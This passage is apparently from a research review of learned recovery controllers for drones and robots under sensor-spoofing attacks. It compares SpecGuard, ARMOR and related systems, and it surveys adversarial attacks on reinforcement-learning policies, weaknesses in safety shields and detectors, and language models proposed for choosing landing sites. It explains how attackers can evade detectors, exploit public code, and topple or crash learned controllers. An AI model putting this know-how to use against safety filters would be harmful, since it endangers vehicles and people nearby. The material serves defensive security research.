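Dash and colleagues concede that an attacker who knew the network or its training data could craft inputs against it. They suggest defending with methods that certify each prediction, but test neither the attack nor the defence. They think an attacker without such knowledge is unlikely to succeed, because copying the network would require querying it and vehicles are closed systems. This argument has weakened since 2021, because the REQUIEM attack of 2024 copied a drone's estimator from recorded flights, without queries. PID-Piper's code and data are also public, which would help anyone training a copy.

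### Two networks trained on normal operation

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learn-to-Respond*, use one network to reconstruct the state and another to steer. After an alarm, the first network computes the present state from trusted records and the commands issued since those records. The second computes a series of commands from recent states, recent commands and a series of target states. The system carries out only the first command in the series, reads the unaffected sensors and computes a new series. Recovery ends when the estimated state reaches the target.

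Recovery-by-Learning had forecast missing readings without using the commands. Including the commands reduced the error of 20-step estimates by 30% to 43% on three simulated systems, which supports the earlier worry about leaving them out. Both networks train only on attack-free data, so the design doesn't require anyone to anticipate the attack.

On a simulated drone flying at 100 metres, the team made the GPS altitude read 20 metres too low. Without recovery, the drone climbed above 110 metres. The learned controller brought it back to 99.8 metres. The original controller, acting on the same reconstructed states, brought it back to 99.7 metres, but more slowly. Recovery speed mattered more in a test with a small four-wheeled vehicle whose position readings were off by half a metre. The vehicle hit an obstacle while the original controller was correcting its course, but the learned controller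 moved it back soon enough to avoid the collision. The paper reports example runs like these and average prediction errors, but no success rates.

Liu and colleagues say that the type of attack doesn't matter because their system discards the attacked sensor's readings, which is true once a detector has correctly identified the sensor and the start of the attack. Their threat model assumes such a detector, and their experiments began recovery a fixed number of steps after the attack began. For the simulated drone, this delay was 10 or 40 steps of 10 milliseconds, so the alarm effectively came within 0.4 seconds. In DeLorean's tests, a stealthy GPS attack ran for 15 seconds or more before the alarm. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't handle hidden attacks, which would leave it without trustworthy records.

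The four-wheeled vehicle's onboard computer was too slow to run the networks, so a lab computer ran them and sent commands over Wi-Fi. Recovery therefore also depended on the wireless link.

### SpecGuard: mission rules as rewards

The earlier systems try to prevent a crash or return the drone to its planned path, but a drone can avoid crashing or get back on its path and still fly into a restricted area. Autopilots already let operators set limits on where a drone can fly, such as a minimum altitude or a minimum distance from buildings. SpecGuard trains its recovery policy to follow these limits.

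The team first wrote 12 such rules in Signal Temporal Logic, a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time. Two examples are

$$G(\text{obstacle distance} > 5), \qquad F_{[t_i,\,t_j]}(\text{distance to waypoint} < 5)$$

$G$ means the condition must always hold, and $F$ means it must hold at least once in the given period. Distances are in metres.

Each rule then becomes a reward that depends on how well the vehicle obeys it. For an obstacle at distance $d$, the reward is

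$$\rho(d) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{2}{1+e^{-k(d-5)}} - 1 & \text{if } 0 < d < 5 \\[2mm] 1 & \text{if } d > 5 \end{cases}$$

where the constant $k$ sets how steeply the reward falls. With $k = 1$, the drone gets 1 beyond 5 metres, −0.46 at 4 metres and −0.91 at 2 metres. A similar function rewards staying within 10 metres of the path. It gives almost 1 on the path, 0.73 at 9 metres and nothing beyond 10.

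Training adds up the rewards for all the rules. A drone 4 metres from a building gains 1.46 by moving out of range and loses only 0.27 if this takes it 9 metres off its path, so the policy learns to make the detour. Policies trained instead with a reward of 1 for obeying a rule and 0 for breaking it had a violation rate of about 25% even without an attack. With the graded rewards, the policies broke no rules in 500 simulated missions for each version of SpecGuard.

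The policy reads the vehicle's position, velocity, acceleration and orientation. It outputs a small movement forward, backward, left, right, up or down, which the software translates into commands for the autopilot.

### Training against an attack agent

The first phase of training contains no attacks. In the second, the policy trains against an attack agent, another learned policy that chooses which sensor to falsify, by how much and for how long. The agent earns reward for disrupting the mission, staying undetected and attacking at difficult moments, such as a change of flight mode. If $J$ measures the disruption, $\theta$ the recovery policy's parameters and $\psi$ the agent's, training seeks

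$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\psi}\; J(\theta, \psi)$$

by updating one side while holding the other fixed, then switching. It stops when neither side's average reward changes much.

A GPS spoofer can shift each coordinate by up to 50 metres, and attacks on other sensors have their own ranges, so there are too many possible attacks to cover in training. To reduce this problem, Dash and colleagues use DeLorean's state reconstruction, which gives the policy a position with a much smaller error than the spoofed one. In ten simulated missions, the mean squared position error was 3.3 after reconstruction, compared with 10.3 for a denoising network and 18.9 for ordinary sensor fusion.

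The team measured each part's contribution by removing one part at a time and running 1,200 simulated missions with each reduced system. The violation rate in the table is the share of intended rule violations that an attack caused.

| Version | Violation rate | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Complete SpecGuard | 13.5% | 92.1% |
| Original controller with reconstruction | 60.4% | 45.8% |
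| Learned policy trained without reconstruction | 67.9% | About half of SpecGuard's rate |

Adversarial training alone didn't produce a robust controller. The policy also needs the reconstruction, so an attacker who contaminates the stored records, without attacking the network itself, could give the policy larger errors than it was trained on.

### Standby or permanent control

SpecGuard has two versions. The standby version takes over after an alarm and returns control when the detector indicates that the attack has ended. The permanent version replaces the ordinary controller for the whole flight.

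Standby control was easier to learn because the policy only had to handle flight after an alarm. Training took about 5 hours instead of 20. Standby control also returned the vehicle to rule-abiding flight about three times faster. Under large, obvious attacks, the violation rates were similar, at 13.5% for standby and 14.8% for permanent control. Under stealthy attacks, they were 14.8% and 18.7%, respectively. The team used the standby version in all later tests.

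The two versions are also open to different attacks, which these figures don't measure. Permanent control exposes the network to false readings throughout the flight, but it has no switch for an attacker to manipulate. With standby control, the network is exposed only after an alarm, though an attacker can cause a false one. The team deliberately triggered false alarms to switch on standby control in its attack-free missions, and the policy broke no rules. A false alarm by itself thus seems fairly harmless to SpecGuard, but these missions didn't combine it with false readings aimed at the policy.

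### What lies behind the 92.1%

The figure comes from 1,200 simulated missions in suburbs, city streets, a factory and other settings. Dash and colleagues attacked one of six sensors at a time with false readings that either stayed constant or gradually grew or shrank. A mission counted as recovered if the vehicle finished within 5 metres of its destination without crashing or stalling. Under stealthy attacks, SpecGuard recovered 90.4% of missions.

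The policy had no collisions, even in the missions that failed. In one failed mission, it kept the drone so far from two obstacles near the destination that the drone landed 7 metres off target. That miss is probably acceptable for safety but might not be for a delivery.

None of the six attacked sensors measures the distance to obstacles. The threat model excludes attacks on lidar and radar, and attacks that project false images into a camera, on the grounds that these target cars rather than drones. SpecGuard therefore avoided collisions in tests where it had the locations of obstacles but only an inexact estimate of its own position. An attacker who could hide an obstacle would undermine the rule that prevents collisions.

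Attacking the GPS and the gyroscope together raised the violation rate to 24%. The team considers such attacks hard to carry out on a moving vehicle and leaves them out of its threat model.

A SpecGuard policy trained only in suburbs had a violation rate of 14.6% among high-rise buildings, so its performance dropped little in unfamiliar surroundings. In tests on real vehicles, a drone recovered in 18 of 20 missions and a rover in all 20, using 14% to 15% more processor time. The team installed SpecGuard as part of the autopilot's firmware for these tests, although SpecGuard's threat model places the module in the trusted computing base.

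### ARMOR: learning to recognise an attack from recent data

*ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) trains a single learned controller in two stages. The controller flies the drone with or without an attack, so it needs neither an alarm nor a handover.

In the first stage, a "teacher" network receives the drone's state and facts that only a simulator can supply: which sensor is under attack, the magnitude of the false data and how long the attack lasts. The network compresses these inputs into a summary of 20 values, and a reinforcement-learning policy learns to fly from the summary alone.

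A real drone can't know these facts, so the second stage trains a "student" network to produce the same summary from the last 200 states derived from the sensors. If $l$ is the student's summary, $\bar{l}$ the teacher's, and $a(\cdot)$ the command that the policy gives for a summary, the student minimises

$$\|l - \bar{l}\|^2 + \|a(l) - a(\bar{l})\|^2 + \mathcal{L}_{attack}$$

The first term makes the summaries similar, the second makes the resulting commands similar, and the third penalises mistakes in identifying the type of attack. In flight, the student replaces the teacher and the policy stays the same.

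On a simulated drone, ARMOR succeeded in 83% to 94% of missions, depending on which of five sensors was attacked, and never crashed. Success again meant finishing within 5 metres of the goal. Under GPS attacks that grew slowly, it succeeded in 80.7% of missions, also without crashing. RARL, an existing method that trains a policy against a learned adversary much as SpecGuard does, succeeded in 63.2% of these missions and crashed in 18.4%.

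The simulated GPS attack may have been easier to handle than a real one. ARMOR's state includes both position and velocity, but its example GPS attack falsifies only position. A network that compares the two could detect that the reported position is changing faster than the velocity allows. Satellite receivers also report velocity, and REQUIEM falsified both position and velocity. All of ARMOR's tests used one simulator and one drone model, and real flight tests remain future work.

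### Attacks missing from the training

The team also trained ARMOR and RARL on attacks against one sensor and tested them on attacks against others:

| Trained on | Tested on | ARMOR: success | ARMOR: crashes | RARL: success | RARL: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Gyroscope | 60% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| GPS | Gyroscope and accelerometer | 50% | 10% | 0% | 75% |
| Gyroscope | GPS | 70% | 5% | 5% | 70% |
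| Gyroscope | GPS and accelerometer | 55% | 8% | 5% | 80% |

RARL's results suggest that adversarial training in general may not protect against attacks left out of the training. RARL succeeded in 78% of missions under gyroscope attack in the main comparison, but in none when its training did not include gyroscope attacks.

ARMOR did much better, but its success rate under gyroscope attack also fell, from 83% to 60%. An attacker who learned which sensor the designers had left out would not need to know anything else about the network. These tests make ARMOR another partial exception to the usual assumption, because they measure what happens when the designers failed to anticipate the attack. However, Dash and colleagues chose the new attacks because they differed from the training attacks, not because they were harmful to this policy.

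### What each attacker could do

The threat models vary more than the headline success rates suggest. For Learn-to-Recover, the table describes the conditions of the 2024 comparison.

| System | What the attacker knows | Sensors under attack | Optimised against the recovery module? | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn-to-Recover, in the 2024 comparison | The vehicle's hardware and software | One at a time | No, the false data followed preset patterns | As for SpecGuard |
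| PID-Piper | Sensor readings and the controller's inputs and outputs; also the alarm threshold in stealthy tests | GPS or gyroscope in tests; the threat model allows others, but not all at once | Partly, by setting the false data just below the alarm threshold | Drastic persistent attacks, changes to the firmware, control of the operating system, poisoned training data |
| Learn-to-Respond | Not specified | One in tests; the threat model allows all | No, the tests added constant errors | Attacks that the detector misses or misdiagnoses |
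| SpecGuard | The vehicle's hardware and software | One; two in an extra test | In training only; tests used preset patterns | Training tampering, software and communication attacks, lidar, radar and camera-projection attacks; the module is in the trusted computing base |
| ARMOR | Not specified | One; two in some tests of unseen attacks | No, but some attacks were new to the policy | Attacks on actuators and onboard software |

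SpecGuard's threat model goes further than its tests. It describes a white-box attacker who can choose the time and place of an attack and optimise it for maximum impact. The attack agent used in training resembles this attacker, but the recovery rates come from tests that used patterns taken from earlier attack code.

### The same systems under a different test

A system's recovery rate also depends heavily on who evaluates it. In Dash and colleagues' comparison for SpecGuard, all five earlier systems recovered between 37.5% and 46% of missions under obvious attacks. In their own evaluations, PID-Piper had recovered 83% and DeLorean 93%. Under stealthy attacks, PID-Piper recovered 100% of missions in its own evaluation but 39.8% in the SpecGuard comparison.

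Part of the drop comes from a stricter definition of success. PID-Piper's evaluation counted a mission as successful if it ended within 10 metres of the destination. Its successful missions ended 5.7 metres away on average, so many would have failed under SpecGuard's 5-metre limit. The new environments also contained obstacles, and more than 90% of PID-Piper's failed recoveries ended in a collision, although it had never crashed in its original tests.

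The comparison was not independent, because the University of British Columbia group that built PID-Piper and DeLorean also built SpecGuard, and designed it to obey the rules used to judge all six systems. The collisions are no less real, but the test favors SpecGuard. ARMOR, from the same group, was compared with two other methods but not with SpecGuard, so its 88% average doesn't show whether it is better than SpecGuard.

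### Why an average can hide a weakness

Let $s(a)$ be the chance that a system recovers from attack $a$. A test on a fixed list of $n$ attacks measures the average, whereas an adaptive attacker looks for the worst case:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(a_i) \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} s(a)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ contains every attack that the threat model allows, including attacks that differ in time, place and pattern of false data. The average can be high even if $s(a)$ is close to zero for some attacks. Running more missions makes the estimate of the average more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the minimum.

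SpecGuard's tests included attacks on the barometer, which had no effect because the GPS and the optical-flow sensor also provide altitude. These attacks improve the average result, but no informed attacker would choose them. The paper also reports a violation rate of at most 3.33% for each sensor. These can't be the rates for attacks on each sensor alone if the overall rate is 13.5%. If they are instead each sensor's contribution to the overall rate, and each sensor received a sixth of the attacks, the violation rate for attacks on the worst sensor is about 20%.

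The risk of failure also depends on location. In both failures that Dash and colleagues describe in detail, obstacles were near the destination and the GPS attack continued during the approach. An attacker who knows the route can wait for a delivery to such a place, where the failure rate could be much higher than the 8% across all missions.

An adaptive test would keep the trained recovery policy fixed and train a new attacker against it, rewarding the attacker for the final distance from the destination or the number of broken rules. SpecGuard's attack agent already has most of the necessary components, but a new one should be trained because the original stopped learning when the policy did and may have missed weaknesses that a new attacker would find. The code for PID-Piper, SpecGuard and ARMOR is public, so other researchers could run this test on any of the three.

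## What attacks on learned controllers imply for recovery policies

Researchers have already run adaptive tests on other learned controllers, such as those that drive small cars or control how four-legged robots walk. How far the results apply to recovery depends on what a recovery policy has in common with these controllers and on how much the rest of the recovery system limits the attacker.

### How a small error reaches the actuators

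Let $s$ be the true state and $\pi$ the policy. In an observation attack, the policy receives $s + d$ and issues a command for that state. The vehicle's true position changes only afterwards, when it carries out a command meant for somewhere else. The attacker picks a new error $d_t$ at every step to achieve

$$\max_{d_0, d_1, \dots}\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t c(s_t, a_t)\Bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_t = \pi(s_t + d_t), \quad |d_t| \le e$$

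where $c$ is the cost of a safety violation and $e$ limits the size of each error. An attacker who only wants the task to fail minimises the total reward instead. The limit $e$ stands in for a detector, and most of these experiments have no other. A real attacker might also have to keep the residuals normal, which would rule out some of the error patterns.

How much a small error can do depends on how steeply the policy reacts. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) uses the standard measure, the Lipschitz constant $L$, which is the most that the command can change per unit of input. It follows that

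$$\|\pi(s+d) - \pi(s)\| \le L\,\|d\| \le Le$$

If $L$ is 20 and $e$ is 0.05, the error can move the command by up to 1.0. If the actuator's commands run from −1 to 1, that is enough to take it from neutral to full power. The policy may react much less in most states, but the attacker will look for states where it reacts sharply.

An attacker can also cause errors by delaying genuine sensor data. *STA* (2026) applies the same bound to driving policies that receive one sensor input late. The error is however much the scene has changed during the delay. For a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second, a position reading that is 0.2 seconds old is off by 2 metres.

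A single wrong command can also cause harm later. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, a different team from the one behind Learn-to-Respond, calculated how much one false observation can add to the expected future cost:

$$\Delta V \le 2Le\left(pC + \frac{\gamma C}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

Here $L$ measures how quickly the policy's action probabilities change, $C$ is the highest cost of a single step, $p$ is the highest chance of entering an unsafe state at the next step, and $\gamma$ discounts later costs. With $C = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $Le = 0.01$, the bound is about 2, so a single shift of one percentage point in the action probabilities could add as much cost as two unsafe steps.

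Liu and colleagues take the $p$ term as a reason to avoid unsafe states. The advice is sensible, but raising $p$ from 0 to 1 only increases the bound from 1.98 to 2.00. Nearly all of the bound comes from the second term, which assumes the worst case for everything that happens later.

### Attacks that raise the reward

The first attacks on reinforcement learning, around 2017, borrowed a method from image classification, using the policy's gradient to find a small error that would change its next action. *ARB4WM* (2026) describes later attacks that struck only at selected moments and others that worked through an opponent's behaviour. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes attackers that are themselves trained by reinforcement learning. Such an attacker can accept a small effect now to prepare a larger one later.

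Most of this work tried to reduce the policy's reward, but a policy can earn a high reward while behaving dangerously. Safe reinforcement learning therefore trains a policy to maximise reward while keeping its expected safety cost within a limit. In many tasks, a policy can earn more reward by breaking the safety rule, as when a car rewarded for speed exceeds the speed limit. Liu and colleagues prove that the best policy in such a task uses all the safety cost it is allowed. Because it operates at the cost limit, a small perturbation is enough to make it unsafe.

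Two attacks have been tested on simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots. One chooses the error that maximises the expected cost. The other chooses the error that maximises the expected reward, which leads the policy to break the rule for a higher reward. Both require access to the policy network and to the networks that estimate its future cost and reward.

With errors of up to 0.05, either attack raised the cost in the car's speed task from 0.16 to 184. The reward also rose, from 561 to 625, so an operator watching only the reward would have seen an improvement. The team also adapted an older attack, which changes the policy's actions as much as possible, to strike only in risky states, but it raised the cost to only 3.7. A recovery policy that withstands a reward-reducing attacker may therefore still be unsafe.

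### An attack learned from recorded driving

The attacks by Liu and colleagues require access to the policy's internals. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. The attacker has a simulator to practise in and 20 recordings of a safe controller doing the task, but can't query the target before the attack.

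The attacker uses these recordings to train three models. The first scores how unlike safe behaviour a state looks, and is trained to distinguish the recorded states from those of a less careful learner. The second is that learner's own policy, which stands in for the target controller. The third predicts the next observation from the current one and an action. At each step, the software searches for the error that would lead the stand-in to the next state that looks least like safe behaviour, and feeds the same error to the real controller.

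In one simulated task, a car normally broke its rules in 0.1 of 300 steps. When the attack introduced errors of up to 0.20, the car broke them in 257. The attack did more damage than random errors of the same size in 12 of 15 test conditions, and more than both attacks by Liu and colleagues in 7. Recordings of another controller trained for the same task worked about as well as recordings of the target, with a median ratio of 1.03 between the resulting costs.

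Fan and colleagues also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 attacked runs, but in none of the 20 runs without an attack and none of the 5 with random errors. The attack put errors into the 130 numbers that the robot's software had computed from its camera image, speed and turning rate. The attacker therefore needs to be able to change values inside the perception software, and nobody has shown that a pattern held in front of the camera could produce the same errors.

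The most important finding for recovery policies is that secrecy gave so little protection. With the public code of PID-Piper, SpecGuard or ARMOR, an attacker could record safe recoveries on their own. The attack might still fail on a drone with different dynamics, which Fan and colleagues didn't test.

### Toppling a walking robot

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) chose a harder target, the policy that had controlled ANYmal robots as they walked through caves and tunnels in a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The policy's designers had trained it with random noise and disturbances, and it rarely failed in the field.

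The team trained an attacker by reinforcement learning to make the robot fall. The attacker lost reward for every step that the robot stayed up and gained it for tilting the robot, shaking it or overloading its motors. It could falsify the robot's measured orientation by up to 3 degrees and change the operator's speed commands by up to 0.5 metres per second. In simulation, it could also push on the feet with up to 15 newtons. Each disturbance could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds.

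The attacker fed the policy false orientation data and false commands, which made it lose its balance on flat ground, both in simulation and on the real robot. The team stopped the real robot before it hit the floor. When the team scaled the orientation errors down to 2 degrees, the robot stayed up. The robot's own estimator was off by almost 3 degrees in ordinary walking, so a detector could hardly flag 2-degree errors without constant false alarms.

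The robot fell only when the attacker combined two kinds of interference. False orientation, false commands, and pushes each failed to topple it on their own, so strictly speaking, this policy withstood the pure observation attack at 3 degrees.

Shi and colleagues also measured how badly ordinary tests miss such weaknesses. On a simpler walking policy, four standard push tests caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the trained attacker succeeded every time with the same maximum force. They then gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the robot in a simulator. Three succeeded, averaging between 4 and 11.5 seconds, while a trained attacker with similar limits needed 1.4 seconds. The preset patterns used to test SpecGuard and ARMOR resemble the push tests more than the trained attacker.

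### How much of this applies to recovery

SpecGuard and ARMOR are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, like the controllers in these experiments. Training such a network for recovery doesn't by itself make its output less sensitive to changes in its input.

The argument about operating at the limit also applies to SpecGuard, at least when an obstacle lies on the drone's path. Its rewards for avoiding obstacles and staying near the path together favour flying just over 5 metres from the obstacle. A position error of 1 metre can then break the 5-metre rule, even though the drone is still about 4 metres from the obstacle.

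As with learned forecasts, an attacker could also push the vehicle into an unusual state before recovery begins. In one of Shi and colleagues' simulations, the attacker turned the robot towards the edge of a staircase before making it fall. A recovery policy is also more likely than most controllers to receive false data, because it runs when an attack is likely to be under way.

One of three reasons to expect less damage in recovery is that standby policies run only for a short time. This is a weak argument for unstable machines, because the simple walking policy fell in under two seconds, but a better one for slow processes or for a drone with plenty of open space around it.

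A recovery policy may also have limited authority. SpecGuard only chooses small movements for the autopilot to carry out, so a false reading can't make the policy flip the drone directly. But if the policy issues ten wrong commands per second and each moves the drone 10 centimetres in the same direction, the drone crosses a 5-metre margin in five seconds.

The best reason to doubt that these attacks transfer to recovery policies is that the policies' inputs are filtered. Fan and colleagues let the attacker alter every input at every step, whereas a system that has correctly removed the spoofed GPS leaves the attacker only the remaining sensors and any false data already in the stored records. That restriction is severe, and the walking robot example shows that such restrictions can decide whether an attack works at all. It protects SpecGuard, which reads a reconstructed state, more than ARMOR,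 which reads states derived from all the sensors. These attacks would therefore more plausibly transfer to ARMOR, though its training on several kinds of sensor attack may make it more resistant.

### What adversarial training costs

Liu and colleagues measured the gains and losses from adversarial training. The table shows results for policies trained and tested against the reward-maximising attack, with the same limit on the errors.

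| Simulated task | Reward lost when nobody attacks | Safety cost under attack, ordinary policy | Safety cost under attack, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, straight run | 11% | 184.1 | 0.04 |
| Drone, straight run | 35% | 78.8 | 6.6 |
| Four-legged robot, straight run | 15% | 120.7 | 1.6 |
| Car, circle | 39% | 89.2 | 1.7 |
| Drone, circle | 49% | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| Four-legged robot, circle | 34% | 80.6 | 3.0 |

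Part of the lost reward came from unsafe behaviour that the policy should have avoided anyway, but a drone that earns half its reward is flying its mission poorly. This loss may be acceptable for a standby policy, which flies only during recovery, but it would be much harder to accept in a permanent controller.

Adversarial training didn't protect well against a new attack. When Fan and colleagues attacked policies that Liu and colleagues had released, it reduced the safety cost in the car's circle task only from 97 to between 65 and 72. In the drone's straight run, the adversarially trained policies did worse than the ordinary one, with costs of 108 to 259 compared with 66. But these tests allowed errors of up to 0.10, while the training Liu and colleagues described used errors of up to 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone. The larger errors, rather than the new attack, probably caused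 some of the failure.

The two studies disagree about whether adversarial training or a regulariser is the better defence. The regulariser penalises the policy during training for any change in its behaviour when its inputs change slightly. Liu and colleagues found that it worked poorly. In the car's circle task, the version that used cost-maximising errors still had a safety cost of 91 under the cost-maximising attack, while their adversarial training reduced it to 1.4. Fan and colleagues found nearly the reverse against their own attack, with a cost of 0.8 for what appears to be the same version of the regulariser and 65 for adversarial training. It also lost about half of the normal reward in the drone's straight run. A designer who had tested against only one of these attacks would have picked the defence that fails against the other.

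A simple safety margin worked surprisingly well. Fan and colleagues tested car policies that drove more slowly because of a different training method and earned 7% to 15% less reward. These policies had no violations under errors of up to 0.10. Under errors of 0.20, they had 29 to 68 violations, compared with 257 for the faster car.

Adversarial training can reduce performance much less. Shi and colleagues trained the finished walking policy further, with a 5% chance that the attacker would replace the random disturbances. Newly trained attackers could then no longer topple the robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. Walking speed stayed almost as accurate as before, within 0.008 metres per second on every terrain. A walking robot usually gains nothing from getting close to a fall, which may be why robustness reduced performance so little here.

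Fine-tuning fixes only what the attacker has found. In a demonstration with the simpler policy, the team first allowed pushes from one side, trained the robot to withstand them, and then allowed pushes from both sides. A new attacker toppled the robot by using the other side. A failed second attack is thus encouraging but doesn't prove that no weakness remains, since each training run tends to settle on one strategy. (Nor would training of this kind reveal a planted backdoor, unless the attacker happened to hit on its trigger.)

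Later work has extended adversarial training to other machines. *Keep on Going* (2025) applies it to humanoid robot walking, and *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) trains a grid controller on falsified voltage readings. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) reports that a simulated aircraft strayed at most 8.0 metres from its path on average when its controller was trained against the worst errors in the aircraft's physical model, compared with 12.1 metres under a conventional controller. In that study, the attacker changed the aircraft's dynamics, not its sensor readings.

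### Smoother policies and certified bounds

A designer can also limit $L$ directly. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) does this for policies that learn by imitation. Reducing $L$ from 20 to 2 in the earlier example cuts the largest effect of an error of 0.05 from 1.0 to 0.1. But it also limits the policy's response to genuine changes. The state would have to change by 0.5, instead of 0.05, before the policy could go from neutral to full power. A drone that has started to tip over may be unable to recover after a change that large.

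Certification tries to prove a limit on the damage. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) uses a policy that adds Gaussian noise to its own inputs, which smooths its average behaviour. If a mission's total reward always lies between $A$ and $B$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected reward can fall by at most

$$\frac{B - A}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\|\Delta\|$$

where $\Delta$ contains the errors of the whole mission. Suppose the reward lies between 0 and 100 and $\sigma$ is 0.1. A single error of 0.05 can then cost at most 40. A hundred such errors have a combined size of 0.5 and a bound of 399, which is no use, because the mission can't lose more than 100 in the first place. More noise lowers the bound but also makes the policy's inputs less accurate. The guarantee concerns the average reward too, which can stay above a threshold even if some missions crash.

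*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) tested a related kind of certificate on a simulated spacecraft landing, a task fairly similar to an emergency landing. Training the policy to avoid risk raised the reward that could be guaranteed under attack, but too much risk aversion made the policy so cautious that the guaranteed reward fell.

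### Shields

A shield overrides the original policy in dangerous states without modifying it. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) built one entirely from learned parts. Xiong's *RAA-LEC* describes the work as a Purdue University project supported by DARPA.

The team first searched for small changes to a robot's state that would make its controller fail. They used the results to train a detector for such states, then trained a second policy to return the robot to states that the detector classifies as safe. The second policy takes over whenever the detector raises an alarm. The shield therefore works much like the standby version of SpecGuard, and it is a learned recovery component by the usual definition.

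It stopped between 82.6% and 100% of the attacks found against the original controllers, and changed their average reward by 5.78%. Xiong and colleagues then ran a new search against the shielded controller:

| Simulated system | Attacks on the original controller that the shield stopped | Reduction in unsafe states found by a new search |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | 91.9% | 22.9% |
| One-legged hopping robot | 97.8% | 28.0% |
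| F-16 aircraft | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Helicopter | 100% | 100% |

(The hopping robot had several controllers. The one shown, like the humanoid's, was trained with a common method called PPO.)

For the humanoid, the new search still found more than three-quarters as many unsafe states as before, although the problem looks nearly solved in the first column. This is the clearest measurement of how much testing with old attacks can overstate the protection a learned recovery module provides. However, the attacks changed the robot's actual state, as a bump or a gust might, and the shield's observations of that state were accurate. An observation attack would mislead the detector and the second policy as well. Xiong and colleagues also say that their shield gives no guarantee, because some states are beyond recovery and the detector was trained only on attacks already found.

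Other shields use equations instead of a trained policy, but they too depend on sensor readings. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a safety filter that receives the same corrupted camera images as the planner can fail along with it. *Not an Accident* (2026) reports that attackers can exploit existing safety filters for humanoid robots to cause collisions.

*Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) describes a filter that works out every state the vehicle could be in, given how many sensors may be giving false readings. From the commands that are safe in all of those states, it picks the one closest to the desired command. For example, a safety rule might let a drone cover at most a fifth of its distance to a wall per step. If one sensor puts the wall 10 metres away and another puts it 4 metres away, the filter limits the drone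 to 0.8 metres, rather than the 2 metres that the first reading would allow. In tests of a similar design, *Secure Safety Filter* (2025), a drone stayed out of unsafe areas with one of its two sensor units under attack. *GUARDIAN* (2026) builds uncertainty about the state into a filter for systems that rely on learned perception.

However, an attacker can then slow the vehicle down by making dangerous states look possible. If enough readings conflict, there may be no command that is safe in every possible state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) notes that shields can leave a system stuck in this way even when its perception is perfect. An aeroplane in this position can't wait for better readings the way a hovering drone can.

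A shield also depends on its commands reaching the actuators. In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that jams the command link, so that the actuator keeps repeating the last command, and leaves the sensor readings unchanged. It crashed every controller in every test on a simulated pendulum, cart-pole and drone. For each system, three of the four controllers were learned and had a conventional backup that could override them, and the fourth was fully conventional. Crashing the drone took an average of 0.65 to 1.24 seconds of jamming. Learn-to-Respond would have had the same weakness in its vehicle test, which relied on a Wi-Fi link.

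## Language models that choose where to recover to

The recovery controllers described so far rely on a target chosen before the flight. If people have since gathered at the planned landing site, the drone needs another place to land. Researchers have begun to use multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, to choose the new site. Unlike most learned recovery modules, these models have already faced an attacker who searched for input that would mislead them.

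### From camera images to a target set

In *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones*, Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues propose a variant of the Simplex architecture with two layers. The lower layer is a conventional recovery controller, and the upper layer is a language model that tells it where to go. They write the model as a function

$$F: \mathcal{O} \times \mathcal{T} \times \mathcal{C} \to \Theta$$

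Here $\mathcal{O}$ contains the observations, such as camera images, $\mathcal{T}$ the possible forms of the target set, $\mathcal{C}$ the context, such as environmental conditions, and $\Theta$ the target's parameters. The model receives the form and fills in the numbers. One form is a strip:

$$T(\theta) = \{x \mid \theta_2 \le \theta_1^{\top} x \le \theta_3\}$$

If $\theta_1$ selects the altitude from the state $x$, then $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$ could be 95 and 105 metres. For a landing, the model would output coordinates for several candidate zones, with a reason for each.

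The team built the lower layer, which returned a drone to a safe altitude faster than two earlier methods after false GPS readings made it descend. The team had not yet built the language model, a verifier for the target, or a defence against manipulated inputs. It illustrated the model's planned role with a drone that has to choose between two crowded buildings and two empty ones. The team eventually wants the model to decide also when the attack has stopped and normal flight can resume, which would give an attacker a second decision to influence.

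They also want to shrink the model to under 0.2 billion parameters so that it can run on the drone, which looks optimistic. *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (2026) describes landing tests in which a model with 0.5 billion parameters gave safety constraints to a conventional planner. In an open field with someone walking near the landing pad, the planner alone succeeded in 34% of trials. Adding the model cut this to 6%, because malformed or invented answers destabilised the planner. The success rate rose to 96% when the same model had retrieved reference text and a fixed answer format.

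### A working version

Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Drones that Think on their Feet*, built the landing part and tested it in a simulated city. Several of them had worked on the original proposal. Their system works in rounds:

1. A neural network estimates depth from the downward-facing camera, and software cuts out the areas that look flat.
2. The language model ranks up to five of these image crops.
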